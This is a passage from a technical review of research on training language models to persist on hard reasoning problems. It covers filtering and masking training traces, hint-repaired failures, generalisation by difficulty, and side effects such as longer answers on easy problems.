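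They also observe that traces tend to repeat checks and backtrack in the middle. In the invented 4,000-token trace, removing the middle fifth would delete tokens 1,600 to 2,400, which contain the entire switch away from the failed approach and most of the approach that worked. The model would then train on a text that jumps from a failing attempt to a nearly finished answer. This may not reduce average accuracy, especially on problems where the first approach succeeds, but it seems a poor way to teach a model what to do after a failure.

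### Reasoning past the answer

The 1,400 tokens of repeated checking are a better candidate for removal. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu et al., 2026) used a third model to edit 4,780 correct traces from each of two models. The editor could only delete text after the point where the reasoning already supported the answer. Up to that point, each added sentence tended to make the answer easier for a separate model to predict, but afterward the answer became harder to predict.

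Training on the edited traces raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 36.3% to 45.7% with one source of traces, and from 41.1% to 49.8% with the other. Its responses shrank to about half their previous length or less. Shorter training text alone cannot explain the gain, because the model scored 29.0% when He and colleagues cut similar amounts from the end of each trace without regard to where the reasoning had concluded.

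The benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model that already wrote short solutions. It gained about two points with either source. With one of them, the whole gain came from three more correct answers on a 40-problem benchmark, and accuracy fell on a 500-problem benchmark.

These edits also move the end-of-reasoning token earlier. In the invented trace, it would come after 2,600 tokens instead of 4,000, so the model would learn to stop once it had finished the work. This is compatible with persistence, which only requires the model to give up less often on problems it hasn't solved.

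Applying this rule to filtered data can remove useful checks. Every trace in the training set is correct, so a check that follows the right answer can only confirm it or cause confusion. On a new problem, the model's first answer may be wrong, and the same check might find the mistake. If an editor removes all such checks, the model may learn to settle on the first answer it reaches, which is close to the premature confidence that Gai and colleagues describe.

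Wang, Liu and Ren's results partly support this worry. When they deleted everything after the first correct answer from their training traces, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy under repeated sampling fell from 50.7% to 47.2%, although its deterministic score rose. When they masked that text instead, the sampled score was 51.0%, about the same as with full traces. This may be partly because masking keeps the text as context, so the end-of-reasoning token stays in its original position.

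### Too many changes of direction

Dead ends are harder to judge than repeated checks because a model that abandons an approach may be recovering from a mistake or giving up too soon. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained four student models on each model's traces.

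The R1 traces were easier to learn, with training loss settling at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss traces. Yet all four students scored lower on five mathematics benchmarks after training on R1 traces than after training on gpt-oss traces. The gap was about five points for three of the students and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B (29.5% against 50.5%). Neither longer training nor a larger token limit at test time closed the gap.

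Loss was a poor guide because it depends mostly on routine text. R1 traces contain more almost certain tokens, such as the digits in a simple sum, which lower their average loss. The two sets had similar losses on words that mark a step in the argument, such as "perhaps" or "thus". This qualifies Chandra and colleagues' result, in which the traces with lower initial loss also taught more.

Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two models explore. A language model labelled each step in the traces, and 33% of R1's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 23% of gpt-oss's. After one proposal, R1 went straight to another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. R1 often listed ideas without working any of them out, much like the underthinking described earlier, and its students learned to do the same.

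To test this, they deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained again. Students trained on gpt-oss traces lost more accuracy than students trained on R1 traces, which lost little and improved on a few benchmarks. A missing step breaks a chain of deductions, but no later step depends on a suggestion that the model never followed up.

They then sorted the R1 traces by the share of steps containing words such as "another" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the lowest share raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half gave 56.2%. The filter recovered 2.2 points of a 5.3-point gap, so either frequent branching is only part of the explanation or counting words is a crude way to detect it.

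Removing the longest 20% of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so a developer who wants persistence should not filter out traces for being long. The traces to drop were those that kept changing direction. Filtering those out should also spare most recoveries, because R1's traces average more than 200 steps, and one or two changes of approach are a tiny share of that.

### Keeping the failures

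The case for training on failures is clearest in tasks where a program can check every step. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on clean solutions. The models then explored from partly finished solutions while a checker marked the branches that failed. Each failed branch became a training example in which the model reads the branch and learns to output an instruction to return to an earlier step, with a reason. The models then trained on these examples and the successful branches, and the cycle repeated.

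One task was Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle from the Apple experiments. In another, the model had to find a path through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position, so a legal move could lead to a dead end several steps later.

| Task | Training | Solved | Backtracks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden network | Clean solutions | 3.8% | 0.47 |
| Hidden network | With failed branches | 76.5% | 2.14 |
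| Blocksworld | Clean solutions | 29.4% | 0.03 |
| Blocksworld | With failed branches | 50.4% | 4.54 |

Models trained on clean Blocksworld solutions backtracked about once in every 30 problems. Those solutions contained no failed plans, so the models had no examples of how to recover from one. On small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, adding failed branches to the training traces raised the share solved from 65% to 82%.

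Backtracking accounts for only part of these gains. The models trained with failures solved nearly 700 Blocksworld problems that the other models did not, and backtracks contributed to just over 11% of those solutions. These models had also trained on extra successful branches from the exploration, which probably explains much of the remaining gain. Backtracking also helps only when the model does it well. Before any training, the model backtracked about 114 times per Blocksworld problem and solved none. On Sudoku, tripling the training on failed branches made the backtracks more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved.

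Agents show a similar effect. *PivotOPD* (2026) trains them on what to do after a decisive mistake. It reports that, across 72 such mistakes in a text-based household game, agents recovered about nine times as often after training as before. Combining this training with training to prevent mistakes worked better on average than either alone.

Reasoning traces rarely come with a checker for each step, but Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, built recoveries by checking only the final answer. They cut a model's failed traces at the midpoint, had the model write five continuations of each, and kept those that reached the right answer. They then trained the model on these continuations, with the failed half masked. On a 2025 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 37.5% after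 training on the same number of recoveries.

Part of that difference may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than the recoveries. Failed traces come mostly from hard problems and successful ones tend to come from easy ones, so the two training sets probably differed in difficulty. The first half of a failed trace may also contain no mistake, in which case the continuation has nothing to recover from.

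Chen, Gao and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning stops improving with more data because it lacks examples of recovery. When the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 traces, ordinary fine-tuning's competition score fell from 35.3% to 30.0%, but the score from training on a single round of recoveries also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%. Training on recoveries reached 43.3% with 10,000 traces only when they added a second round, built from attempts that had failed again after the first cut. A mixture of 4,000 ordinary successes and 6,000 recoveries scored about the same on that competition (43.5%) and slightly better on most other benchmarks.

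Masking the mistake may not always be necessary. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) pretrained models on artificial school mathematics problems with wrong steps inserted, each followed by a marker for going back. Within a reasonable range, adding more mistakes improved accuracy, and masking them made no important difference. In that data, however, the correction came immediately after the mistake. A real trace may contain a thousand tokens of wrong reasoning before the correction, and training on all of them would teach the model a lot of bad reasoning along with one correction.

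### Training on the turn

These results suggest that masking dead ends is better for teaching persistence than deleting them. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, an outcome filter kept 46 traces, and the model recovered from a failed first approach in only six of them. If the developer deletes the dead ends from those six, the first approach appears to work in all 46. Training on them would make good first approaches more likely but give the model no examples of what to do when an approach fails.

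In the 4,000-token trace, a loss mask meant to teach persistence would exclude the 1,300 tokens of the failed approach from the loss but keep them as context. The model would train on the 100 tokens in which it identifies the failure and switches to another approach, and on the 900 that follow. The developer could then remove all but one of the repeated checks and keep the end-of-reasoning token right after it in the loss. If too few attempts recover without help, the developer can resample from failed traces, as Chen, Gao and colleagues did, or repair them with hints.

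The difficult part is finding where the trace turns from the failed approach to a new one. If the mask ends too late, it covers the step that identifies the failure, and the model learns to carry out a second approach but not to start one. If it ends too early, the model is trained on the last steps of the mistake. Cutting every failed trace at its midpoint ignores where the turn occurs, and a language model that reads the traces will sometimes put the boundary in the wrong place. Ending the mask slightly early seems less harmful than ending it late, since a few extra tokens of bad reasoning matter less than losing the decision to try again.

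## Does a model trained on persistent traces persist on harder problems?

No published experiment appears to have combined removing the traces in which a model gives up, masking the final answer, fine-tuning on the remaining traces and reporting results by difficulty. The case for this combination rests on experiments that included some of these steps.

The closest evidence comes from Igbinedion and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi study, in which fine-tuning on successful traces that contained no worries about capacity or tokens cut give-ups by more than half. Two other experiments fine-tuned models on successful traces that were longer or contained more retries, but did not specifically filter out give-ups. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning on correct traces are less directly relevant, though some separate easy problems from hard ones. A visual search experiment targets giving up directly and reports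 results by difficulty, but it uses reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures.

### Giving up less and solving more

Training on persistent traces could make a model give up less on problems like those it trained on. It could also make the model give up less on harder problems, or even solve more of them. Developers usually want more solved problems, but a model can give up less at every level of difficulty without solving more of the hard ones.

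Suppose training lowers the share of attempts that quit from $q$ to $q'$, and leaves the success rates of persisting and quitting, $s_p$ and $s_q$, unchanged. The pass rate then rises by

$$(q - q')(s_p - s_q)$$

If persisting on a hard problem almost never works, the second factor is close to zero, and cutting quits achieves almost nothing.

Training a model to give up less often may barely raise its success rate on harder problems. Suppose a model solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles gets each move right 99% of the time but gives up in 60% of its attempts, whatever the number of disks. If training cuts the rate of giving up to 10% at every size, the model solves 25% of seven-disk puzzles instead of 11%, and 7% of eight-disk puzzles instead of 3%. With nine disks, its success rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, and with ten it still solves practically none.

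Ren and colleagues saw something similar early in real training runs, when they fine-tuned models on long mathematics traces. On programming and science questions, scores often fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting level. Responses tended to be longest when scores were lowest, and in these long responses the models kept exploring unproductive paths. Later in training, responses became shorter and more accurate. A developer who tested such a model after one pass through the data might conclude that it had learned to persist but not to solve more problems.

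Sheikh tested whether stopping later is enough by itself to restore accuracy. He took two models that had solved 95.7% of a set of problems before further fine-tuning damaged them, and blocked the tokens that end the output until each model had closed its reasoning trace. For the model damaged by instruction data, the share of responses with a closed trace rose from 26% to 91%, but accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 74.1%, less than half of what it had lost. The other model had trained on answers alone, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.5% to 19.9%. Because these models were damaged and not just prone to stopping early, the test is better evidence about forced continuation than about training.

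### Fine-tuning on successes with more retries

*ICPRL* (2026) comes close to a controlled comparison of persistent and non-persistent successes. It fine-tuned one group of models on stronger models' solutions to interactive physics tasks, most of which had taken 5 to 10 attempts. A second group trained on the same number of examples, all solved on the first attempt. The second group did well on its first attempts at new tasks, but the first group improved more over ten attempts and finished ahead.

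This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to use its failures. But the test gave every model ten attempts, so it didn't measure whether a model would keep trying when it could stop. The environment also shows the model what went wrong after each attempt, which is feedback a model doesn't get when working through a proof.

Agents that work in a computer terminal do have to decide when to stop. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the first part of completed runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with cutoffs from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in a benchmark of terminal work.

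| Cutoff in tokens | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successful attempts that recovered from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that short cutoffs make agents stop too early, intermediate ones let them learn useful recovery, and long ones make them persist too much. Successful attempts took an average of 12.7 rounds of interaction at the 16K cutoff, compared with 10.8 at 12K, but the number of successes was no higher.

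The table supports the first part of that account better than the rest. The number of recoveries rose with the cutoff, but so did the number of successes without a failure. Recoveries made up 78% of successful attempts at 4K and 75% at 16K, so the agents didn't become better at recovery in particular. The gain at short cutoffs may also come simply from truncated runs having no ending. With a 4K cutoff, the only examples of finishing a task come from short runs, which could teach an agent to finish early.

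Agents trained on longer runs also solved a smaller set of tasks more consistently. Between 12K and 16K, the number of tasks solved at least once fell by three, while the number solved only once or twice in eight attempts fell from 12 to 9. Dang and colleagues improved the results at 16K by selecting among the long runs. They first trained an agent on short beginnings, then only on the continuations to which this agent assigned the highest probability, and successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. This selection favours continuations the agent might have generated itself, rather than the most persistent ones.

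### The AIME ladder

In 2025, the main evidence on difficulty came from the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted these problems into four levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning traces on its own, on correct traces from DeepSeek-R1.

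On medium problems, training on about 1,000 such traces raised models' scores from roughly 10% to 90%. Traces on algebra worked about as well as the same number on geometry, but length and style mattered. Short traces, or traces from Google's Gemini, left the model below 90%. This looks like a change of policy, because traces on almost any kind of mathematics produced the gain as long as they showed long, self-checking work.

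On hard problems, the models trained on about 1,000 traces reached only about 25% accuracy. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of traces but levelled off near 65%, even for a model trained on about a million. Every model struggled on the hardest problems.

Sun and colleagues attribute failures on hard problems to errors that accumulate across steps. They split one geometry problem into four steps and gave each step separately to a model trained on 1,000 traces. The model answered the first two correctly every time, the third in 87.5% of attempts and the last in 37.5%. Multiplying these rates gives 33%, close to the 37.5% it scored on the whole problem. A model that fails this way has already persisted, so training it not to quit would help only if it also learned to find its mistakes.

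The size of the jump on medium problems should be read with some caution. Sun and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels by hand, using the results of six models, two of which had been trained on about 1,000 traces. A problem that those two solved reliably but the original model did not would naturally count as medium. Each level also contains only a handful of problems.

The plateau has not proved to be a general limit on learning from traces. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on reasoning traces in a separate stage at the end of pretraining. The share of 2026 AIME problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33.3% before that stage to 96.7% after it. On the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the share rose from 24.3% to 96.9%.

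These scores count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so they can't be compared directly with Sun and colleagues' averages. The same report also describes a comparison in which the versions from before and after the stage received identical fine-tuning and were scored on single attempts. The later version led by only 3.8 points on HMMT. Much of the larger gap may therefore have been ability that a short round of fine-tuning could bring out without the stage.

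### Traces from hard problems

An outcome filter keeps fewer traces from hard problems than from easy ones, as the invented two-problem example showed. Several experiments suggest that this imbalance affects performance on hard problems, though none isolates the effect completely.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on the 421 of them that ended in a correct answer. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on the 2025 HMMT, while the model trained only on correct traces scored 43.3% and 33.3%. *Hint Tuning* attributes the difference to the filter removing long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. The trace lengths are consistent with this, since their standard deviation was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 among the correct traces. But the filtered set was also less than half as large, and the experiment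 had no control trained on 421 unfiltered traces to separate the effect of losing those long traces from the effect of having less data.

Yandex reports a more direct comparison from its own trace data but gives no figures. Training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered scores on hard mathematics. Limiting the data to solutions under 8,000 tokens also lowered scores substantially, while removing short solutions did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. Selecting traces with backtracking improved scores only marginally beyond selecting long traces, and selecting for verification brought no further improvement.

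If long traces from hard problems already contain most of the useful backtracking, a developer may gain little by filtering for it separately. However, Yandex selected traces for a good behaviour rather than removing those with a bad one, and a long trace can contain plenty of backtracking and still end with the model giving up. Yandex also ran these experiments late in pretraining, using billions of tokens and traces written by other models, so the results may not carry over to a small round of fine-tuning on a model's own successes.

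Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them, then fine-tuned models on narrow bands of difficulty. The gains from training on only easy or only hard examples did not carry over to the full range of difficulty. Using only hard problems would therefore be a poor way to correct a training set that leans towards easy ones.

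On the hardest problems, a model produces no correct traces to train on. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row, rewrote them in easier formats such as multiple choice, and applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning to the rewritten versions. The model then did better on the original versions too. Because it had trained on the same problems in another form, this result shows transfer between formats but does not show transfer to new problems of similar difficulty.

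### Repairing the failures

Another way to obtain traces from hard problems is to help a model at the point where it gets stuck. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, the demonstrator, write traces for 2,500 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a tutor with access to a reference solution. The student, a four-billion-parameter model not trained for long reasoning, later learned from the finished traces.

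The procedure for each problem runs as follows.

1. The demonstrator writes a trace and a solution. If the tutor accepts the solution, the trace goes into the dataset unchanged.
2. If not, the tutor finds the last paragraph that made progress and deletes everything after it.
3. The tutor adds a hint in the demonstrator's own style. The weakest hint names only the next goal, and the strongest carries out the single step that is blocking progress. Hints get stronger when the demonstrator stalls and weaker when it advances.
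4. The demonstrator continues from the hint, and the cycle repeats until the tutor accepts the solution or the budget runs out.

The demonstrator often ignored hints or ended its trace as soon as it reached one. Every hint therefore begins with a statement that the reasoning is not finished, and the procedure blocks the end-of-reasoning token for the next 200 tokens. The resulting data show a model continuing where the demonstrator had stalled, so the experiment is relevant to persistence even though Mahdavi and colleagues did not design it for that.

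Of the 2,130 accepted traces, 768 needed no hint. The table compares students trained on different sets and tested on 90 recent AIME problems and 45 olympiad proofs. Each student attempted every proof 32 times, and each attempt was scored from 0 to 7.

| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more | Problems with such an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
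| All traces written without hints | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 | 5 |
| Successes without hints | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 | 5 |
| Successes and repaired failures | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 | 6 |
| The same, without traces that stalled under the strongest hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 | 8 |

Training on the 768 successes alone is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with an outcome filter. It recovered about two fifths of the improvement in the mean proof score (0.07 of 0.18 points) and none of the improvement on AIME. High-scoring proofs became more frequent, but only on the five problems where the student had already produced some. Adding repaired failures increased their number further and extended them to up to three more problems.

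Three more problems out of 45 is a small difference, and the training sets weren't matched. The sets with repairs are more than twice as large and include problems the demonstrator had failed. The 768 successes also came from one attempt per problem, so sampling each problem several times would probably have produced correct traces for some of the failed ones. Part of the gain may come from the mathematics in the hints, which the tutor took from a reference solution. Masking the hints during training might settle this, but Mahdavi and colleagues did not try it.

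Students trained on repaired traces did learn something from the places where hints appeared. Without any tutor, they wrote hint-like passages of their own in 23% to 30% of proof attempts, while students trained without hints wrote none. Their word choice became less predictable right after these passages, which suggests that they were exploring. Attempts with such passages scored half a point higher, but when Mahdavi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, the difference shrank to between 0.08 and 0.16 points. The passages were mostly a sign that a problem was at the edge of the student's ability.

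Training on repairs also made some student models less likely to end a proof attempt on their own. After Mahdavi and colleagues removed 219 traces in which even the strongest hints had brought no progress, the number of attempts that did so rose from 820 to 927 out of 1,440. Models apparently learn to continue without making progress when they are trained on traces that do the same.

### Longer problems than in training

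A problem can also be harder because it needs more steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse a model that has learned individual steps and must chain them into a task it has never seen. They prove that the expected loss on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on the steps:

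$$R_{\text{task}} \le C \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $C$ depends on the length of each step but not on $T$. A model that makes few mistakes per step can therefore handle longer chains than it has seen, but the bound loosens as steps are added. In the paper's experiments, models trained on short chains of symbol operations generalised to longer ones, provided the trace explicitly tracked the current state.

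The training problems need not resemble the harder ones. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on the Countdown traces, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.0% to 26.0%. A weaker 20-billion-parameter model hardly improved, on these or on easier competition problems. Ren and colleagues conclude that strong models learn procedures such as backtracking, while weak ones tend to copy the length of the traces.

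This seems to conflict with Yandex's finding that easier problems hurt, but the starting points were different. Ren and colleagues began with base models that rarely reasoned at length, so almost any example of trial and error could help, though training on actual mathematics traces still did much better. A reasoning model that already backtracks would have less to gain from easy examples.

Ren and colleagues also found that training the same 14-billion-parameter model on lower-quality written solutions, without reasoning traces, reduced its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Their results support transfer only when the model is strong, the traces are good and the training lasts long enough.

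In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) ran a stricter test on longer problems. They built a dataset of 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then had them judge statements with longer proofs. One group of models learned to write the proof, including the backtracking of a systematic search, before giving a verdict, and the other learned to give the verdict immediately.

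Models that wrote proofs usually did better when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. When the statements were similar to each other and the proofs long, they did worse, by as much as 50 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model on the deepest set. They generally made fewer wrong judgments, but failing to finish became a serious problem.

These models had learned to search and backtrack, and on longer problems they kept going without reaching a verdict, which is nearly the opposite of giving up. But the experiment compared training with and without proofs. It did not vary how persistent the proofs were. A model that answers immediately may also do well by spotting a shortcut, and Tong and colleagues found that even correct verdicts did not always come with valid proofs.

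Models sometimes fail to finish hard questions outside logic too. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), models fine-tuned to show particular character traits sometimes gave no answer to graduate-level science questions, mostly ones that were also hard for the original model. Raising the output limit did not recover the missing answers, since the models that answered did so long before reaching the limit.

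How well small models perform after fine-tuning on puzzles depends heavily on the task. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), the best model solved 97% of Blocks World puzzles similar to its training data and 81% of puzzles outside it. On Tower of Hanoi, the best result was 11% on puzzles similar to the training data and zero on puzzles outside it. Persistence could not have helped the Tower of Hanoi models, because they had hardly learned the task.

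### Persistence through reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how far training on success alone can extend a model's abilities. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) studied 20 models that had been trained with rewards for correct answers, and compared each with the reasoning model it started from. He split each gain on mathematics and physics into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. To allow for luck, he subtracted the reverse case, problems that only the original model solved.

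The net gain from newly solved problems was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of those successes held up. With tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from whether the model finished its answer. When the original model had enough tokens, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often.

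Fine-tuning on correct traces initially moves a model in the same direction as this kind of reinforcement learning, so a similar pattern seems likely. A model that gives up and guesses also counts as finished under Yang's definition. If outcome rewards had often stopped the model from giving up on problems it could solve, some of those problems should have been newly solved, but few were. Training aimed specifically at reducing giving up could still have a larger effect.

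In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on persistent traces. The models, which read both images and text, had to answer questions about tiny details in large pictures by zooming in on one region after another. A judge model classified 75% of one model's failures and 85% of another's as giving up or answering too soon. The judge agreed with a human on 96% of a small sample.

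Whenever a model answered wrongly during training, Sarch and colleagues deleted its last piece of reasoning and its answer but kept the record of where it had looked. They inserted a sentence saying that the evidence was not yet decisive and forced the model to zoom again. Between 18% and 29% of failed attempts then succeeded. They trained the models on these longer attempts, masking the inserted sentence and penalizing the wrong answers along the way. The models also learned to judge whether an answer deserved another try.

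| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 61.9% | 50.0% |
| The same, forced to use every turn at test time | 68.8% | 62.7% | 52.8% |
| Extra fresh attempts at unsolved problems | 74.5% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| Persistence training | 78.7% | 67.5% | 66.0% |

In this setting, persistence training raised scores by 16 points on hard problems and about 5 on the others, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also reduced early stopping by 14 percentage points. Forcing the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to keep searching barely helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones, so the persistence-trained model had learned more than to search longer. It checked regions more systematically and changed its approach after a failed search.

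This is limited evidence about reasoning traces. Each zoom gives the model new information, whereas a model that keeps thinking about a proof has only its own text. At test time, the system also asked the model whether to retry and forced it to continue if its answer favoured retrying. The training set already consisted of difficult examples, so the hard test problems were not clearly beyond the trained range. The gains did transfer somewhat to other tests, with scores rising 4.9 points on searches for even smaller objects and 7.2 points on maps and charts.

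When Sarch and colleagues removed the separate penalty for wrong answers along the way, accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 65.1% on hard problems, but from 78.7% to 73.0% on easy ones. Most of the benefit on hard problems therefore didn't depend on that penalty, which is encouraging for fine-tuning because it can't penalise failures. But the rest of the training still made the model less likely to produce attempts that never recovered, so it wasn't equivalent to fine-tuning on the successes alone.

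## What does the training cost on other problems and after later fine-tuning?

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training it to persist on hard problems can also change how it handles easy and impossible ones. Other damage appears only when someone later fine-tunes the model for a different purpose.

### Longer answers to easy problems

Extra persistence on an easy problem mostly wastes tokens. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, collected problems that a model already solved in every attempt, then tracked the length of its answers to them during further training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made the answers longer, on training problems and new ones.

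The result for reinforcement learning is surprising, because the algorithm scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its weight in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

When every attempt succeeds, the numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, so the extra length must come from training on other problems. Wu and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on hard problems and, to a lesser extent, on problems the model always solved. They conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard problems and then does so everywhere. They counted these words only during reinforcement learning, so the model's longer answers after fine-tuning may instead come from imitating long training traces.

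Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, blame long answers on the common practice of leaving easy problems out of reinforcement learning, because the model then earns its rewards mostly on problems that need long answers. They trained a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on a set weighted towards moderately easy problems, dropping only those it solved in all 16 attempts. Over six benchmarks, the model's average answer shrank from 11,491 tokens to 6,270, and its average score rose from 61.7% to 63.9%.

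This doesn't establish that leaving out easy problems lengthens answers, because no comparison run left them out. Training also limited attempts to 16,000 tokens, which at first cut off more than 15% of them. Those attempts earned no reward, so training favored shorter answers whatever the mix of problems. When Bounhar and colleagues continued training on harder problems under the same limit, the average answer shrank further, to 5,712 tokens. The savings came from problems with long answers. On the easiest benchmark, which consists of school mathematics problems, answers grew from 1,792 tokens to 2,124 in the first stage and ended at 1,893.

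Wu and colleagues target the easy problems. When all 32 attempts at a problem succeed, they cut off any attempt that is more than three standard deviations longer than the average and score it again, so an attempt that loses its answer earns no reward. This rule affected only about 0.5% of attempts. Training also limited the length of all answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model's answers on a 500-problem mathematics benchmark shrank from 3,557 tokens to 1,369, and its accuracy rose slightly. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, they shrank to 861 at about the same accuracy, but the model's score on the 2024 AIME, where the problems are harder and it needed more space, fell from 72.4% to 65.3%.

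A developer who fine-tunes on filtered traces could use a similar rule and drop unusually long traces only from problems that the model always solves. This would keep the long traces from hard problems, which help with persistence. However, the threshold has to suit the number of attempts. With ten attempts at a problem, no trace can be more than three standard deviations longer than the average, so the original rule would never remove anything.

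### Traces of constant length

Ideally, a model would work briefly on easy problems and longer on hard ones. Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026), in *m2sv*, tested for this with a map-reading task. The model receives a map of a road junction and a photograph taken there, and must identify which marked direction the camera faced. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads images and text, on about 4,400 Gemini 2.5 Pro traces that ended in the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 39.8%, compared with about 31% for guessing.

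In a test on 200 examples, Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, wrote longer traces for the examples that people took longer to answer. The fine-tuned model wrote short traces of nearly the same length for all of them, and further reinforcement learning did not change this. Before fine-tuning, the model's traces were long, and their length did not consistently match difficulty either. So the training did not remove an ability to adjust effort, though it did not teach one either.

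The training data may explain why. The example trace that Shin and colleagues print describes the photograph, goes through each direction in turn, and then gives an answer. A fixed routine like this tends to produce traces of about the same length. The outcome filter was also weak, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47.2% on the task. About half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses by the earlier formula, and those traces wouldn't show how extra work solves a hard example.

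Shin and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models often commit to a direction too early at symmetrical junctions, where several directions look plausible. On another test of spatial reasoning, fine-tuning helped most when the models answered directly. When asked to reason first, the model without fine-tuning did as well or better.

### Fewer changes of course

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. One version was fine-tuned on correct traces that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote for a set of physics problems. The other was trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems. On 80 new problems of the same kind, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 39.4% to 58.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.1%.

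They sampled 100 attempts per problem and counted explicit corrections of earlier work, such as "I made a mistake". The table gives averages per attempt. The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages and the accuracies.

| Model | Tokens, solved | Tokens, failed | Backtracks, solved | Backtracks, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,594 | 9,406 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuned on correct traces | about 5,400 | 12,477 | 10.4 | 19.9 |
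| Reinforcement learning | 5,399 | about 9,200 | 20.6 | 27.7 |

After fine-tuning, failed attempts were a third longer but contained over a third fewer backtracks, so backtracking per thousand tokens fell by half. A developer who measured persistence by trace length would have concluded that it had improved. Woodward and colleagues think the model was imitating the wordiness of its training traces.

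They conclude that reinforcement learning moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve. Part of that shift may come from a change in which attempts were solved. If training had only turned some typical failures into successes and left the traces unchanged, solved attempts would have averaged about 18 backtracks, which would account for roughly two thirds of the rise from 12.9 to 20.6. This can't explain the drop after fine-tuning, because the average over all attempts fell from 24.2 to 14.4.

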